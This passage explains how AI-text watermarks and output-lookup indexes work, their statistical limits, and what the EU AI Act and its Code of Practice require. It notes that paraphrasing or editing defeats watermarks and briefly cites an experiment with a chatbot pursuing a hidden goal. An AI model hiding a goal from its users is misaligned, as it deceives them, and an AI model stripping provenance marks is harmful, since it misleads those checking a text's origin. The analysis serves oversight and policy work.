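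The green-list arithmetic makes a drop that steep plausible, even with three-quarters of the words still there. A token still counts as evidence only if neither it nor the token before it has changed. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance of that is $0.75^2$, or 56%. The surplus in the 200-token message shrinks from 30 green tokens to about 17, and $z$ falls from 4.2 to 2.4. If each list depends on the four previous tokens, only $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the evidence survives and $z$ falls to about 1, a score that one human text in six reaches. Designers have a reason to accept this loss, because when a list depends on a single previous token, somebody who collects enough marked text can work out which words tend to follow which and forge the mark.

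Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but to disappear if someone replaces every word. Another model can paraphrase the text in seconds, so the watermark works well for identifying replies that people paste unchanged, but poorly when someone is trying to hide where the text came from.

False alarms can outnumber real finds when marked texts are rare. Suppose a newspaper tests 1,000 readers' letters of 200 tokens each, 10 of which came straight from ChatGPT. At OpenAI's rates, the detector would flag 8 of those 10 and about 10 of the others, so more than half of the flagged letters would be false alarms. If the ten writers had changed a quarter of the words, the detector would flag only about 2 of their letters, along with the same 10 false alarms.

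An investigator usually doesn't know which provider to ask, and each company's detector recognises only its own watermark. If the investigator ran a letter written by a person through ten detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, there would be a nearly 10% chance that at least one would flag it.

Failing to find a mark means little, because some AI-generated text carries none. OpenAI is introducing its mark "only for users in the European Union at first", according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), and Rijo reports that businesses using its API can choose whether to add it. Coverage of Claude is wider. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry the mark worldwide, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. But anyone who runs an open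 model controls the software that draws the tokens and can leave the mark out.

### Searching the provider's stored outputs

If a provider has kept everything its models wrote, it can search those records for the text. An exact search would fail if the text had been edited, so the index has to tolerate changes. One simple way to do this is to split each reply into overlapping runs of eight words and store a hash of each run. A 200-word reply has 193 runs. If an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, each run has about a 10% chance of surviving, so about 19 would still match. An unrelated text would rarely share more than a stock phrase or two.

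Such an index will miss a complete paraphrase, but software can also compare texts by meaning. Krishna and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023), using a database of 15 million generated texts. After another model had paraphrased the texts, searching the database still identified 80–97% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. A large provider would have to search billions of replies, and a larger database is more likely to contain a reply that resembles a text the provider's system didn't write.

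Lookup also works on short replies if they are distinctive, and it can reveal far more than a watermark, which makes it more dangerous too. A matching entry can lead to the time, the account, the system prompt and the rest of the conversation, if the provider or deployer has kept them. Even a yes or no could tell an abusive partner with a copy of a letter whether the other person had asked a chatbot for help writing it. Outsiders should get no more than that unless a court orders otherwise.

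The main weakness is that somebody has to keep the outputs. A letter that surfaces after the provider has deleted its copy will match nothing. A provider could keep the hashes after deleting the text, which would take about 1.5 kilobytes per reply at 8 bytes per hash. That would be much less intrusive than an archive of conversations, but anyone with access to the index could still check a guess about what a chatbot had written for somebody.

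A match can also mislead. If someone asks a chatbot to repeat a politician's speech word for word, the provider's store will contain the speech, and a careless search would attribute it to the chatbot. If the speech was already public, the entry's timestamp would reveal the error. Watermarking is less vulnerable to this abuse, because a model copying a text has almost no choice of words and so leaves almost no watermark.

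### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that what their systems generate is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. Providers do not have to mark texts generated before these dates, so an investigator will often find no marking in them.

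The duty applies to more than the large AI companies. If a bank in the EU fine-tunes a provider's model and offers the result to customers under its own name, as the imaginary bank did with BankGPT, it becomes a provider itself. It can rely on the model developer's watermark, but it is responsible for making sure the watermark is there.

The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published in June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the law. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the section for providers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list does not include xAI, Amazon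 or DeepSeek, which must still comply with Article 50(2) if they offer their systems in the EU.

For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, the Code requires both a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and a watermark in the content. Plain text has no place for metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark. Its definition of plain text explicitly includes text that appears in a chat.

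Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, is exempt. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, has said that the drafters discussed this threshold with the major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The limit is reasonable because a short text contains little evidence of which system wrote it, but it leaves out much of what chatbots say to customers. For example, BankGPT's one-sentence mortgage recommendation would be exempt, though most replies from the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would not.

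Providers must offer a free detector, but for plain text they may restrict it to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. The drafters allow this because they think unreliable results could mislead the public, and the readers' letters suggest they are right. However, the voter with the unsigned message can't test it and has to find a journalist or an official who will. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for such organisations, and OpenAI is also starting with researchers, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The restriction is supposed to last only until better methods become standard.

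Several smaller provisions would help a court or regulator:

- A user of a detector can download a signed result with a hash of the text, the detector's identity and the time.
- A provider that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognises old marks. If it closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities.
- By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the text that shows which detector to use. A signal of that kind would spare the investigator from trying ten detectors and collecting ten chances of a false alarm.

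Logging is optional under the Code. A provider may store outputs for lookup as a supplement to watermarking, but lookup alone does not satisfy the law. A provider that stores outputs must limit the log to outputs, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. The drafters added that nothing in the provision creates a "general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts". This protects users' privacy, and it means a company can follow the Code in full and still have no record of any conversation. The AI Act will separately require logs for high-risk systems.

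The Code requires equally little documentation of human review. Under Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. To rely on that exception, a signatory outside the regulated media needs a review policy and a named person or organisation in charge, but it does not have to document the review of any particular text. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 do not count superficial grammar checks as review. Without a record of each review, though, an inspector who finds an unlabelled article has little evidence beyond the publisher's word that an editor did more than check the grammar.

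### Whether ordinary chat replies are exempt

A company might argue that a chatbot's reply is too fleeting to need a mark, since it appears in real time and often has only one reader. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain two points relevant to this argument.

Point 87 exempts some industrial and business-to-business systems. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the organisations concerned may see it, and there must be safeguards against leaks. The exemption expressly excludes systems that serve the public or consumers. An assistant that drafts maintenance instructions for a factory's own engineers could qualify, but a bank's customer chatbot could not.

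Point 88 concerns content that is "ephemeral and consumed immediately, without being recorded, stored or disseminated further", with video games and virtual reality as examples. Providers may leave such content unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed to it know that AI is generating it.

Ordinary chat replies almost certainly fall outside this exemption. Most chatbots keep a history that the user can reopen, and anyone can copy a reply into an email. Marking is also feasible for replies of more than 200 tokens, since Anthropic and Google already do it. Point 88 of the guidelines doesn't mention chatbots, and the guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could eventually take a different view. But the Code's treatment of chat text also suggests that the exemption doesn't cover chat replies.

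A live telephone conversation with an AI caller is a closer case, because it may go unrecorded and the listener can't paste it anywhere. But the provider would have to show that marking the audio was not feasible, which would be hard because audio watermarks exist. As the point is worded, recording the calls would also rule out the exemption, so a campaign that wanted to rely on it would have a small extra reason to keep no evidence of what its caller said.

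### What a detected mark proves

Suppose a customer shows a bank a 300-word letter that promises to waive a fee, and says the bank's chatbot wrote it. The chatbot runs on a Claude model, and the detector finds Claude's mark with a high score, so Claude very likely had a part in writing the letter. But the mark is the same for everyone who uses the model, so a letter the customer asked Claude to write at home would carry it too.

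A provider could in principle give every deployer its own key, so a match would identify the bank. The detector would have to try every key. With 10,000 deployers and the 4.2 threshold, a letter written by a person would have about a 10% chance of matching at least one key, so the threshold would have to be much higher and the detector would miss many real matches. The law does not encourage such tracing either. Under point 94 of the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty concerns how content came about, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Anthropic states that nobody can use its mark to identify a person, an organisation or a chat.

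The mark doesn't prove who wrote a text either. Anthropic acknowledges that detection can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. Anthropic also marks translations, because Claude chooses every word of them, although the Commission's guidelines list AI translation among the minor changes that need no mark. If a Polish customer wrote a complaint to a bank and had Claude translate it into English, the letter would carry Claude's mark even though every claim in it was the customer's.

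A watermark can't show whether the bank's chatbot promised to waive the fee. For that, the investigator needs the bank's log, or a signed receipt if the bank issues them. A watermark doesn't reveal the system prompt either. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, it would have looked the same in replies from the chatbot with the hidden goal and from the ordinary one. It also doesn't indicate accuracy. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a watermarked language model, its wrong answer about bereavement fares would have been marked just as well as a correct one, provided the answers were long enough to carry a mark.
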